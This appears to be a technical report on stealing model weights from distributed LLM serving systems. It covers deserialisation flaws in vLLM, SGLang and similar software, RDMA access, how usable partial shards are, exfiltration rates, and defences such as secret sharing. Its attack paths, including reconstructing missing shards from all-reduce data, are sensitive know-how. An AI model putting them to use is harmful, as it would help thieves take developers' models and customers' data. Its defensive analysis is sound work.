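A second flaw in the same code was much less useful to a thief. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) reports that anyone who could connect to the primary host received everything it broadcast to the secondary hosts. But the broadcasts only described arrays of numbers, which were sent separately, and vLLM's maintainers judged the descriptions useless to an attacker. An attacker could still slow down or block the service by connecting many times without reading the data. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

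A flaw in vLLM's KV transfer did allow code execution. The component involved, PyNcclPipe, sent the cache directly between GPUs but used pickled messages to coordinate the transfer. Operators gave it a private network address, but according to *CVE-2025-47277* in the US National Vulnerability Database, PyTorch's TCPStore ignored that address when listening and accepted connections on all interfaces. PyTorch's developers considered this behaviour intentional when they learned of the problem. An attacker who reached the service could take control of the server, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026).

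vLLM 0.8.5 made the service listen only on the private address. This limits who can connect, but not what a message can do. An intruder already on the private network, for example in a prefill worker, could presumably still have attacked a decode worker.

vLLM's integration with Mooncake, which also moves KV caches between hosts, needed two repairs. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an unsafe deserialisation flaw that version 0.8.0 fixed. MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes pickled messages over unsecured ZeroMQ connections, which vLLM removed as a threat only in 0.8.5. Here too, the service listened on all interfaces. An assessment from April 2025 in the same record lists no known exploitation.

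### The same mistake in several programs

The security company Oligo found almost identical code in programs from several developers. Its report *ShadowMQ* traces the pattern to copying. One vulnerable SGLang file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects for its Max Server. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* reported the findings in November 2025. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, but the official vulnerability records support its main finding. Oligo describes vLLM's multi-host flaw as fixed by the move to V1, but the maintainers left V0 unpatched.

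The developers' fixes differ in how well they would contain an intruder already inside a worker. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in Llama Stack, and Modular switched to msgpack. Both formats carry only data, so even a message from a trusted worker can't contain instructions for Python to run.

NVIDIA added an HMAC to TensorRT-LLM. An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and it lets the receiver reject messages from anyone without the key. But any worker that sends valid messages must have the key, so an intruder in that worker has it too, and the HMAC would do little to protect the other workers.

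### Advisories from 2026

Several programs that separate prefill from decode had the same weakness. *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers LightLLM, whose master node for the two pools unpickled messages from anyone who could reach it. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850* describes a flaw in LMDeploy, which unpickled messages between workers before checking their type, so malicious code would already have run by the time of the check. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* gives the affected versions.

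SGLang had similar flaws in features that are easy to miss on a network diagram. In March, CERT/CC reported one in the system that runs encoders, the parts of a model that process images and other media, on their own workers. According to the advisory, an attacker who exploited it might be able to move to other machines. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another in a backup service for expert parallelism. SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default at the end of July.

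MITRE's *CVE-2026-24254* describes an out-of-bounds write, in which data lands outside the memory intended for it, in the part of NVIDIA's Dynamo that serves models with images and other media. The flaw could lead to code execution, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24254* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Dynamo also had a deserialisation flaw, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-47623* lists only denial of service and data tampering as possible results.

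The table lists the flaws that could let an attacker run code on a machine in a serving system. An attacker can exploit all but the first with only network access to the vulnerable service.

| Software | Vulnerable part | Versions and fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | V0 tensor parallelism across hosts; needs control of the primary host or its traffic | 0.5.2 to 0.9.2; no patch for V0, V1 unaffected | OSV |
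| vLLM | PyNcclPipe KV transfer with V0 | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4; fixed in 0.8.5 | NVD |
| vLLM | Mooncake integration | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4; fixed in 0.8.5 | MITRE |
| LightLLM | master node for prefill and decode | 1.1.0 and earlier | INCIBE |
| LMDeploy | messages between separated workers | 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0; fixed in 0.16.0 | HOL |
| SGLang | separate encoder workers | fixed in 0.5.10 | CERT/CC |
| SGLang | expert-parallel backup | no patch on 16 July 2026 | CERT/CC |
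| Dynamo | serving of images and other media | up to 1.1.0 | Lutra Security |

LMCache, a program that stores KV caches for reuse, reduced the identifier of an image or other media file to 16 bits. That allows only 65,536 values, so two files could share an identifier. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), an attacker could use this flaw to plant false cache entries, although the attack is difficult and requires local access. The flaw wouldn't expose weights. A fix was awaiting acceptance in July.

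CVELogic's *kvcache-ai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* shows no entries for Mooncake. The only flaw it lists for Mooncake's publisher is in another program, KTransformers. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* describes that flaw, which again involves pickled messages on an open ZeroMQ connection. The lack of entries is weak evidence that Mooncake is safe, since a flaw appears in such lists only after someone has found and reported it.

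### Taking weights without running code

A feature that sends weights can expose them even when it works as designed. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC reported six more SGLang flaws, with no patches available. One affects servers without API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. An attacker who can reach such a server can tell its workers to broadcast their weights and so collect the whole model.

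The description resembles R-Fork's older method of copying weights to a new instance. API keys would block this attack, but another of the six flaws can reveal keys if the operator has set only the administrator's key.

vLLM's API key also leaves some functions open. vLLM lists several web addresses on the same server that don't require the key, including one that updates the model's weights. Reaching it would let an intruder change the model, though not read it. A development mode, which vLLM's maintainers warn against using in production, allows callers to run any of the engine's internal methods. They recommend a reverse proxy, a separate server in front of vLLM that passes on only approved requests.

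### What a peer can read or write in memory

RDMA has its own permissions. When a worker registers a region of memory with its network card, it chooses whether other machines may read the region, write to it or both. The card rejects any request that lacks the region's remote key, goes outside the region or involves an operation the worker hasn't allowed.

Suppose a GPU has 50 GB of weights and a 20 GB KV buffer, and the worker registers only the buffer. An intruder with a read key could copy up to 20 GB of customers' cached keys and values, but a request to read from a weight's address would fail. With a write-only key, the intruder could replace part of a customer's cache and change the answer, but couldn't read anything. The intruder couldn't run code on the GPU's host with either key, unless another flaw allowed the false data to trigger it.

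This protection depends on what the worker registers. If it registered all its GPU memory as one region, a read key for the cache would also give access to the weights. R-Fork and ModelExpress register weights so that new instances can copy them. The network card checks the key and the connection, but it cannot detect whether an intruder controls the program using them.

Operators can reduce the risk by registering the cache and the weights separately and deregistering the weights once a transfer ends. RDMA also supports memory windows, which give another machine temporary access to part of a registered region. Both measures limit how long a stolen key is useful.

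In a rack such as the GB200 NVL72, a worker that has mapped shared GPU memory on another tray can read and write it much like its own. With DWDP, the shared memory has to include expert weights, because the GPUs fetch them from each other.

| What the intruder has | What it gives access to on another machine | Weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a communication group | data that the other workers send | no, unless their software sends weights |
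| Write key for a KV buffer | the ability to alter cached keys and values | no |
| Read key for a KV buffer | cached keys and values | no |
| Read key for registered weights | the registered part of the shard | yes |
| NVLink mapping | the shared block of memory | only if the block contains them |
| Code execution in a worker | everything the worker can read | yes, its whole shard |
| Code execution in a router or master node | requests, addresses and credentials | not directly |

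### What an isolated network achieves

The developers reply to most of these flaws by saying they never intended the services for open networks. vLLM advises operators to put the hosts on an isolated network, block all incoming connections except those to the API server, and let only trusted hosts reach the internal ports. An attacker on the internet then couldn't connect directly to the internal services in the table above.

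Some operators evidently don't do this. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ services reachable from the public internet and identified some as production servers for AI models. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the total doesn't show how many models were exposed.

An isolated network still needs a way in for customers' requests, and an attacker may be able to use it. vLLM can download images from addresses that customers provide. Unless the operator restricts those addresses, a customer can direct the server to a service on the internal network. vLLM's optional code interpreter creates a similar problem, because it runs model-written code in a container that may be able to reach the internal ports.

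Network isolation protects less once an intruder controls a trusted host. The secure network that vLLM's maintainers recommended for the V0 flaw would make it harder for an outsider to divert traffic, but it wouldn't stop an intruder on the primary host from attacking the secondary hosts. The firewall has to allow the connection between them because the instance can't work without it.

An operator can give each instance its own network segment. A break-in at one instance then doesn't give direct access to the others, which limits the disruption and the number of customers affected. Segmentation does little to protect the model, because each instance holds a complete copy. An intruder who can move freely among the hosts in one segment can find all the weights there.

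Prefill and decode pools are harder to isolate from each other, because the router may pair any prefill instance with any decode instance. In DeepSeek's early 2025 layout, an intruder on a decode host would have good reason to try to reach the prefill pool, because four hosts there held the whole model. The operator could block all traffic from decode to prefill except what KV transfer needs. The intruder would then have to find a flaw in the transfer software, and both vLLM and LMDeploy have had such flaws.

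Inside the isolated network, an operator can make an intruder's further steps difficult by using message formats that carry only data, keeping storage credentials away from workers and registering only the KV buffer for RDMA. An intruder in one worker would then need another flaw to take over the next, though the original flaw may work again if it is in software that all the workers run.

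## What could a thief do with part of the weights?

An intruder who reaches only one worker or host still gets part of the model, and how useful that part is depends on how the operator split the model. No published study seems to have measured how much of a model's ability a thief could recover from the weights on one GPU or host of a frontier-scale service. The closest evidence comes from research on shrinking models and from models that developers deliberately divide into exposed and hidden parts.

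### What is missing, and whether the rest can run

If tensor parallelism splits a model across two hosts, a thief who copies the weights from one host gets half of every large matrix. The stolen half is a narrower model, with all the layers but only half the attention heads and half of each feed-forward block. Its pieces fit together, so it would run, but every block would add only part of the correct result. In the earlier example with two GPUs, a thief with GPU 1's weights would compute (2, 5) instead of (14, 2), and the next block would start from the wrong numbers. Shoeybi and colleagues also split the table of token vectors by token, so the thief couldn't process half the vocabulary.

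When a pipeline splits a model across two hosts, a thief who copies the weights from one host gets half the layers, each complete. The first host has the table that turns tokens into hidden states, but lacks the output matrix that turns the last hidden state into token probabilities. The second host has the output matrix, but nothing to produce the hidden states its layers need as input. All layers accept and return hidden states of the same size, so a thief could attach a new output matrix to the first half and train it.

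The thief might also get the output matrix from the public service. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovers it through an API, if the API returns the probabilities of all tokens or lets customers adjust individual logits. The same logits can come from a different matrix with correspondingly transformed hidden states, so the thief would still have to fit the recovered matrix to the stolen layers.

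A stolen part of the weights is easiest to run when the model was split by expert parallelism. In DeepSeek's layout, each host has all the attention weights, the router, the shared expert and some of the routed experts. Since the router uses only a few experts per token, a thief could set the missing experts' scores to minus infinity, and the router would pick the highest-scoring experts that remain.

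### Running a model without some of its experts

Operators face the same problem when a GPU fails and the experts it held are lost. In *ReviveMoE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a recovery system for Huawei's cloud that can keep serving the model without those experts. To measure how much this harms the answers, they disabled between 1/64 and half of DeepSeek-V3's routed experts, the same ones in every layer, without retraining the model.

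The complete model averaged 68.3% over ten benchmark scores. It averaged 64.1% with every fourth expert disabled and 63.1% with every second expert disabled. When the researchers disabled the half of the experts that the model used most on each test, the average fell to 54.2%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 64.1% to 11.1%. Most of the other tests are multiple choice, so even a badly damaged model gets some answers right by guessing.

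These results suggest that a thief might not need the smallest complete set to get a usable model. DeepSeek's prefill instance had four hosts, each with 72 of the 288 expert copies in a layer. A thief with three hosts would lack 40 to 72 of a layer's 256 experts (16% to 28%), and a thief with two would lack 44% to 56%. If the results of Li and colleagues carry over, three hosts would be enough for a model close to the original on these tests, and two might be enough for a usable one.

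A single prefill host lacks at least 72% of the experts, and a single decode host lacks at least 94%, far more than Li and colleagues disabled. An earlier study removed up to 80% of a model's experts without retraining, but that model could only translate.

Engineers disagree about whether an operator should accept such losses. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) argues that a service with an unreachable expert is no longer running the intended model. This gives an operator good reason to restore the expert, but a thief may be content with a slightly worse model.

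### Choosing which experts to remove

Research on pruning, which means removing parts of a model to save memory, has gone further in measuring what a model can do without. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, ranked experts by how much they contribute when the router uses them. The score of expert j is an average over the tokens sent to it:

S_j = average of g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖

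Here g_j(x) is the weight the router gives the expert for token x, and ‖f_j(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. An expert with an output of size 5 and a router weight of 0.1 contributes 0.5 for that token. The researchers ran sample texts through the complete model, then removed the lowest-scoring experts in each layer without retraining.

With half its experts removed, Qwen3-Coder-480B averaged 61.9% on two coding benchmarks, down from 63.6%. Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, fell from 63.1% to 62.4%. But removing the half that the router used least often cut the averages to 1.0% and 5.6%. A model with half its experts can therefore score nearly as well as the original on coding or close to zero, depending on which experts remain.

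The good results also depend on the task. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, applied the same method to two 30-billion-parameter models and tested them on work from a web-hosting company. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-30B kept 99.1% of its score on classification and similar tasks but only 70.3% on writing tasks, while the second model, Nemotron, kept 42.8% on writing. On one writing task, composing email templates, most of the loss came from invalid formats, broken layouts and answers that ran on without stopping. A thief could repair some of these faults with ordinary software.

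### Missing layers and narrower layers

For pipeline parallelism, the closest comparison is research on removing layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of layers whose output was similar to their input, then repaired the model with a small amount of training on public text, using a single GPU. Llama-2-70B could lose nearly half its layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, dropped sharply to the level of guessing. Qwen models reached that point after losing about 20% of theirs.

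Knowledge tests understate how much removing layers harms a model. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers harmed reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested two models of seven and eight billion parameters that solve problems through long chains of reasoning in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME24, which consists of competition maths problems, fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed 10% of its layers. Further training on 10,000 worked examples didn't restore its ability to benefit from longer reasoning, although the researchers don't rule out that retraining on a much larger scale could.

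Half the shards of a tensor-parallel model form a half-width model, which resembles one made by width pruning, where attention heads and parts of feed-forward blocks are removed from every layer. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the first paper in NVIDIA's Minitron work, cut a 15-billion-parameter model to eight billion. The follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), cut Llama 3.1 8B to two versions of about four billion parameters, one narrower and one with fewer layers, and the narrower one was more accurate overall.

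Both Minitron studies relied on distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the complete one. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish model, gives the training objective. For every token, it compares the probabilities that the complete model (p) and the smaller model (q) assign to each word piece v in the vocabulary:

L = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Minitron got strong results this way with less than 3% of the original training data, but it needed the complete model to supply p.

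| Study | Model | What the researchers removed | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasby and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | half the experts, lowest contribution first | none | coding: 63.6% to 61.9% |
| Lasby and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | half the experts, least used first | none | coding: 63.6% to 1.0% |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | every second expert | none | ten-score average: 68.3% to 63.1% |
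| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | half the experts, most used first | none | ten-score average: 68.3% to 54.2% |
| Rasymas and Kvedaras | Qwen3-30B | half the experts, lowest contribution first | none | writing: 70.3% of the original score |
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | nearly half the layers, mostly late ones | brief, on public text | little change in MMLU |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | about 10% of the layers | none | AIME24: close to zero |

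### A thief can't choose

The researchers used the complete model to decide what to remove, whereas a thief gets whatever the machine held. The experts on one host may be numbered consecutively in the model, or they may be a mixture that the load balancer placed there to even out the work. Neither method selects experts for how well they work without the others.

A thief who took the weights from the first host of a two-host pipeline would lack the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues advise never removing. The second host has the final layer but lacks the early ones, which the researchers expected to matter more because every later layer depends on their output.

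A thief would also find it harder to repair the model than pruning researchers do. Brief training on public text requires only the stolen part, but distillation requires the complete model's probabilities. The thief could send prompts to the public service and train on its answers, but these show only the chosen tokens, not the probability of every alternative. Pruning results are therefore closer to the best a thief could expect than to a typical outcome, unless the thief does much more training than the researchers did.

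### Models that developers divide on purpose

Some developers want to run a private model on a customer's device without giving the customer the weights. They keep part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware-isolated memory, and leave the rest on an ordinary GPU for speed. The customer can read the part on the GPU, much as an intruder on one host could read the weights stored there.

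Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, attacked five such designs. Their attacker started from a public model with the same architecture, copied in the exposed weights, and trained the resulting model on the private model's answers to queries. The number of queries was less than 1% of the number of training examples. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a small image classifier, on a ten-category image test. The last column gives the average result across three classifiers and four datasets, relative to an attacker who saw no private weights.

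| What the TEE hid | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| first four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| 20% of layers, chosen at random | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| the largest 1% of weights and the non-linear layers | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

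Hiding a fifth of the layers therefore lowered the thief's result on this test by only about three percentage points. The attack worked so well partly because the private models were adapted from public ones, whose weights were a good substitute for the missing layers. A thief who stole part of a frontier model trained from scratch would have no such substitute. But many companies serve their own fine-tuned versions of open models, and a thief who took one host's share of such a model could fill the gaps with weights from the public version.

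Zhang and colleagues also proposed TEESlice, a design in which the developer trains only small added pieces on private data and hides all of them. This reduced the attacker's relative accuracy to 1.23, close to the result with everything hidden. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism don't separate valuable weights from worthless ones this way, so every shard contains some weights the developer paid to train.

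### Hidden layers in a language model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on language models in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. They hid only the last of Llama2-70B's 80 layers. Their attacker knew the architecture, replaced the hidden layer with a randomly initialised one, and trained the resulting model on 51,000 examples collected by querying the complete model.

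The copy scored 73 in reasoning, compared with the original's 74, and 60 in reading, compared with 65. It fell further behind in maths (42 compared with 53), world knowledge (40 compared with 53) and code (19 compared with 25). The researchers call this nearly complete recovery, which seems generous for the last three, but the copy was clearly a useful model.

When the researchers hid the first two layers instead, the attack did about as badly as with the whole model hidden. With a few early layers hidden, the copy kept almost none of the original's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, compared with 72.3% when only the last layer was hidden. An attacker can therefore have more than 97% of a model's layers and still fail to get it working.

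The reason is that every later layer was trained on the hidden states that the original early layers produce. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified and infinitely deep model, replacing an early layer with imperfect weights makes the final hidden states of all tokens multiples of one another, so the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. Real models are finite and have feed-forward blocks that the proof leaves out. The experiments also limited the attacker to 51,000 to 500,000 examples. A thief could use far more compute to train two missing layers, and the study doesn't show how well that would work.

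### Disguised weights

Another approach puts all the large matrices on the GPU in disguised form. The TEE might reorder a matrix's columns and multiply each column by a secret number. The GPU multiplies the inputs by the disguised matrix, and the TEE reverses the changes in the result. A thief who copies the GPU's memory gets all of these matrices but must work out the disguise to recover the original weights.

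Attackers have repeatedly broken schemes for protecting weights. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so an attack called ArrowMatch could match disguised columns to those of a similar public model. A defence called ArrowCloak changed the directions by adding a shared vector. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke ArrowCloak by exploiting a mathematical pattern in the disguised weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) extracted parameters from TaylorMLP, a scheme for publishing weights in protected form.

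*MirageNet* (2026) explains that when only some weights are disguised, an attacker can often pick them out because they look unlike the rest, and then build a close copy from the others. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a general attack on this family of disguises and two additions meant to stop it. None of these attacks directly helps a thief with an ordinary serving shard, because the other weights are absent from it rather than disguised.

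### Learning the missing part from a running service

The attacker that Huang and colleagues studied could query the hidden layers. An intruder who stays on one host can do something similar by watching the service run normally.

With tensor parallelism, each host receives the total of every all-reduce. Subtracting the host's own contribution from that total gives the missing part's contribution. In the earlier example, the total is (14, 2) and GPU 1 computed (2, 5), so GPU 2 must have contributed (12, −3). If the model is split across two hosts, an intruder on one can do this for every block and every token. The intruder also has the block's input, the complete hidden state.

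That would let the intruder train a replacement for the missing half of each block separately, which should be much easier than learning the whole model from its answers, but small errors in the replacements could build up from block to block. In a pipeline, an intruder on the first host would have less to train on, because they would see the hidden states that the host sends on and the tokens that come back, but nothing from the layers in between.

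Nobody appears to have demonstrated either attack on a serving system. Taking the data out would also be difficult. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the all-reduce results take up about 2.6 MB per token, so ten million tokens would produce 26 TB, nearly 190 times the size of the weights. The intruder would probably have to do the training inside the data centre or use only a small sample.

### What a shard reveals about the design

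Even a shard too small to run usefully reveals some of the model's architecture. The shapes of its matrices give the size of the hidden state. With tensor or expert parallelism, a thief can also count the layers from a single GPU, and can usually find the total number of attention heads by multiplying the number on that GPU by the number of GPUs. The router has one set of weights for each expert, so a thief could count all 256 routed experts in a DeepSeek layer from a decode GPU that holds only two of them.

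The weights also show the number format, for example one byte or half a byte per parameter, and how the developer scales the numbers to fit it. The names and shapes of the weight tensors can reveal shared experts, compressed attention or an extra prediction layer. Some choices, such as how many experts the router picks for each token, don't appear in the weights, but an intruder could find them in the worker's memory or the model's configuration file.

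A competitor may already know some of this. The 2024 attack on production APIs recovered the hidden state's size and the output matrix without access to any machine. Architectural details also make other attacks easier. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that imitation works much better when the copy has the same architecture as the original.

Part of the weights may also be enough to read customers' text. In tests by Luo, Shao and colleagues, an attacker with the model's weights recovered prompts almost perfectly from the first layer's KV cache. Those keys and values depend only on the tokens, their positions, the table of token vectors and the first layer's own weights. The first host of a pipeline has all of these weights, and so does every GPU in DeepSeek's layout if each keeps a full copy of the token table. So a thief who copied KV caches from a storage server could probably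 recover the prompts with the weights from a single GPU.

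## Does splitting the model make stealing all of it harder?

Splitting a model protects it from intruders who can reach only some of the machines that hold its weights. A flaw that leaks one worker's memory exposes at most that worker's shard. Someone who pulls a GPU out of a server gets at most that GPU's shard, and usually nothing, because GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If an instance spans many hosts, an intruder with full control of one host gets only part of the model, which may be hard to use.

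The table compares how much of the weights an intruder could get from two layouts.

| What the intruder has | One copy on one eight-GPU host | One copy on four hosts (DeepSeek's prefill layout) |
|---|---|---|
| The memory of one worker or GPU | about 1/8 | about 6% |
| Administrator's access to one host | all | up to 30% |
| Administrator's access to every host | all | all |
| Read access to the complete checkpoint | all | all |

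Splitting a model within one host doesn't stop that host's administrator from stealing all of it. A split across hosts helps only if the administrator can't reach the other hosts or a complete checkpoint.

The operator also has more chances to notice an intruder who needs to take over several hosts. If monitoring caught 20% of break-ins (an invented figure), an intruder would have an 80% chance of taking over one host undetected, but a 41% chance of taking over four. Guo and Tomlinson recommend watching how processes communicate with each other, which could expose someone moving between hosts. This may be difficult in a serving system, where workers constantly exchange large amounts of data.

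### When one cause opens every host

Suppose an intruder has a probability p of taking over any given host in a year and needs k hosts for a complete copy. If the break-ins are independent, the probability of taking over all k in a year is p^k. With p = 5% and four hosts, that is 0.05⁴, or 0.000625%.

Some failures would open all the hosts together. If a shared cause of this kind occurs with probability q, the total becomes:

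P = q + (1 − q)·p^k

With q = 1%, the result for four hosts rises to about 1%, or 1,600 times the figure that assumes independence. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for a real data centre.

| Hosts needed | Independent break-ins only | Shared cause of 1% | Shared cause of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5.10% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 0.35% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
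| 16 | practically zero | 1.00% | 0.10% |

Going from one host to two greatly reduces the risk of all the weights being stolen, but going from four to sixteen barely reduces it further, because by then nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Two hosts with a 0.1% chance of a shared cause are safer than sixteen with a 1% chance.

Operators usually start all their hosts from the same software image, so a malicious package in that image would run on every host. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that used a malicious package called torchtriton to target PyTorch, which vLLM depends on. Shared credentials or a dishonest administrator can also expose every host. The NIST draft counts autonomous AI agents as insiders too.

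An intruder who controlled the scheduler could probably also start a program on every host in an instance, because schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes decide which jobs run on which machines. The hosts' baseboard management controllers, which can update a server's firmware and control how it starts, also share a management network.

Even without a shared cause, one break-in can make the next easier. Suppose an intruder still has a 5% chance of breaking into the first host but, once inside, has a 50% chance of breaking into each further host. The probability of breaking into all four is then 0.05 × 0.5³, or 0.625%, which is a thousand times the probability if the break-ins were independent.

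### Shards from different instances

The number of hosts in one instance can also overstate the protection, because every instance of the same model has the same weights. If six instances each split the model in the same way across two hosts, an intruder needs any one host with the first half and any one with the second, even if they belong to different instances.

If each host independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one of the six hosts with the first half of the model is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. The chance is the same for the second half, so the chance of both halves being stolen is 0.265², or about 7%. That is higher than the 5% risk for a single host with the only complete copy. But if all twelve hosts had complete copies, the risk would be 46%, so splitting the model still makes theft less likely for a fleet of a given size.

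An intruder doesn't have to control the hosts at the same time. A shard copied in March can be combined with one copied in June, as long as the operator hasn't changed the model in between.

### Getting the weights out

A thief with access to all the weights still has to send them out of the data centre. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at one byte each. At 100 Mbit/s, sending them takes about 15 hours:

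671 × 10⁹ × 8 / 10⁸ ≈ 53,700 seconds

At 10 Gbit/s, it would take about nine minutes.

If the operator limits each host to 100 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls four hosts can send a quarter of the model from each and finish in under four hours. With a 100 Mbit/s limit on the whole site, sending the model takes 15 hours, however many hosts the intruder controls. An intruder willing to lose some quality could halve either time by converting the weights to half a byte per parameter before sending them.

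A site-wide limit on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers, but text takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, the 266,000 tokens per second from one of DeepSeek's decode instances come to about 8.5 Mbit/s of plain text, though web protocols add a good deal more. An intruder who used all of that capacity would need about a week to send the weights and would cut off the customers. One who used only 1% of it to avoid notice would need about two years. The limit becomes less effective as the service grows, because ten decode instances need ten times the capacity while the model stays the same size.

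Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for RAND's strictest security level, requires operators to keep weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network with a minimum of software. Operators must also physically limit the bandwidth at each enclave's boundary, to prevent theft of the weights even if other protections fail. If a transfer between enclaves exceeds the limit, they must use encrypted physical media.

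Such a limit works only if it covers every way out. Limiting the gateway that sends answers to customers wouldn't stop an intruder from copying the weights out over a fast management network or a storage link to another site.

### Secret sharing

An ordinary shard contains real weights. Secret sharing instead splits a number into parts so that nobody can learn anything about it from one part alone. To share a weight W between two hosts, the operator picks a random number R, gives R to one host and W − R to the other.

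For example, suppose all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 100. The weight is 37, and the operator picks one share, R = 81, at random from 0 to 99. The other share is 37 − 81 = −44, which becomes 56. A thief who has only the 56 can't rule out any weight from 0 to 99, because each weight matches exactly one value of R and all values of R are equally likely. A thief with both shares adds them to get 137, and the remainder is the weight, 37.

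Each share is as large as the original model, so two hosts would need 671 GB each for DeepSeek-V3. But a thief with only one share would have nothing to repair or retrain, unlike a thief with half the experts.

Multiplying a known input X by the weights W is easy when the weights are split into two shares, R and W − R. Each host can multiply X by its own share, and the two results add up to the correct output because XR + X(W − R) = XW. A tensor-parallel all-reduce sums partial results in much the same way.

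The nonlinear steps are difficult because, as in tensor parallelism, the hosts can't apply the function f to their shares separately. For example, if f replaces negative numbers with zero, shares of 8 and −5 for the value 3 would give 8 instead of 3. The hosts could add their shares first, but an intruder in one host would then see the true output of the multiplication. With the inputs and enough outputs, the intruder could calculate the weights by least squares.

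To keep the weights secret, the hosts therefore have to share the activations as well, and exchange messages at each nonlinear step without revealing the values. This is a form of secure multi-party computation. Sharing the activations also complicates multiplication. If one host has x₁ and W₁, and the other has x₂ and W₂, the product is:

(x₁ + x₂)(W₁ + W₂) = x₁W₁ + x₁W₂ + x₂W₁ + x₂W₂

Neither host can compute the two middle terms alone, so the hosts must exchange data to multiply. Each nonlinear step also needs at least one exchange. An 80-layer model has four such steps in each layer: two normalisations, the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions, and the activation function in the feed-forward block. That makes 320 nonlinear steps for every generated token.

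*Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025) notes that multi-party computation reduces exposure but often requires complex protocols. The paper proposes a rival method, which creates an incentive to emphasise the drawbacks, but the arithmetic supports the point. Secret sharing also doesn't help when a single cause exposes both hosts. For example, an administrator of both can add the shares to recover the weights.

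### Making old shards useless

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way, with less overhead, to stop a thief from combining shards collected at different times. Long and colleagues presented the paper in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They work at Pluralis Research, which wants large groups of strangers to train and serve models on their own machines.

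Pluralis wants to share the income from a model among the people who supplied computing power, which would be difficult if any of them could take the model and run it elsewhere. Each participant therefore holds the weights for only one pipeline stage. But an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every stage.

To prevent this, the system regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages. It multiplies the last matrix of one stage by a random matrix M and the first matrix of the next stage by the inverse of M. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers. The participants then discard M.

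Suppose, using single numbers instead of matrices, that one stage ends by multiplying by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 2, for a total of 12. With M = 5, the weights become 30 and 0.4, and the total is still 12. With M = 2 at the next change, they become 60 and 0.2. A thief who copied the 30 before the second change and the 0.2 after it would get a total of 6, which is wrong. The missing factor is easy to guess here, but in a real model it is a random matrix with thousands of rows and columns.

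Participants see the latest M while they apply it, so an attacker can convert weights from one step to the next. For models like today's language models, the attacker needs every stage within three consecutive steps. The probability of getting them is approximately:

P ≈ (n − 2)·(3aR)^S

Here n is the number of steps, a the share of machines the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each stage, and S the number of stages. With a change every 30 seconds, a year has about 1.05 million steps. If the attacker controls 0.1% of the machines and the system has 20 stages with ten copies of each, the attacker's probability of success over a year is less than one in 10²⁴. Without the changes, the attacker would almost certainly succeed.

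The protection is much weaker when the attacker controls a larger share of the machines and the pipeline has fewer stages. For an attacker with 1% of the machines in a ten-stage pipeline, the exact formula gives a 78% chance of success within a year. Long and colleagues want 3aR to be small, for example below 0.2, but here it is 0.3. The formula also assumes that the system randomly reassigns machines to stages at every step. Long and colleagues propose keeping machines in their stages and making new ones wait two steps, which would make the attack harder.

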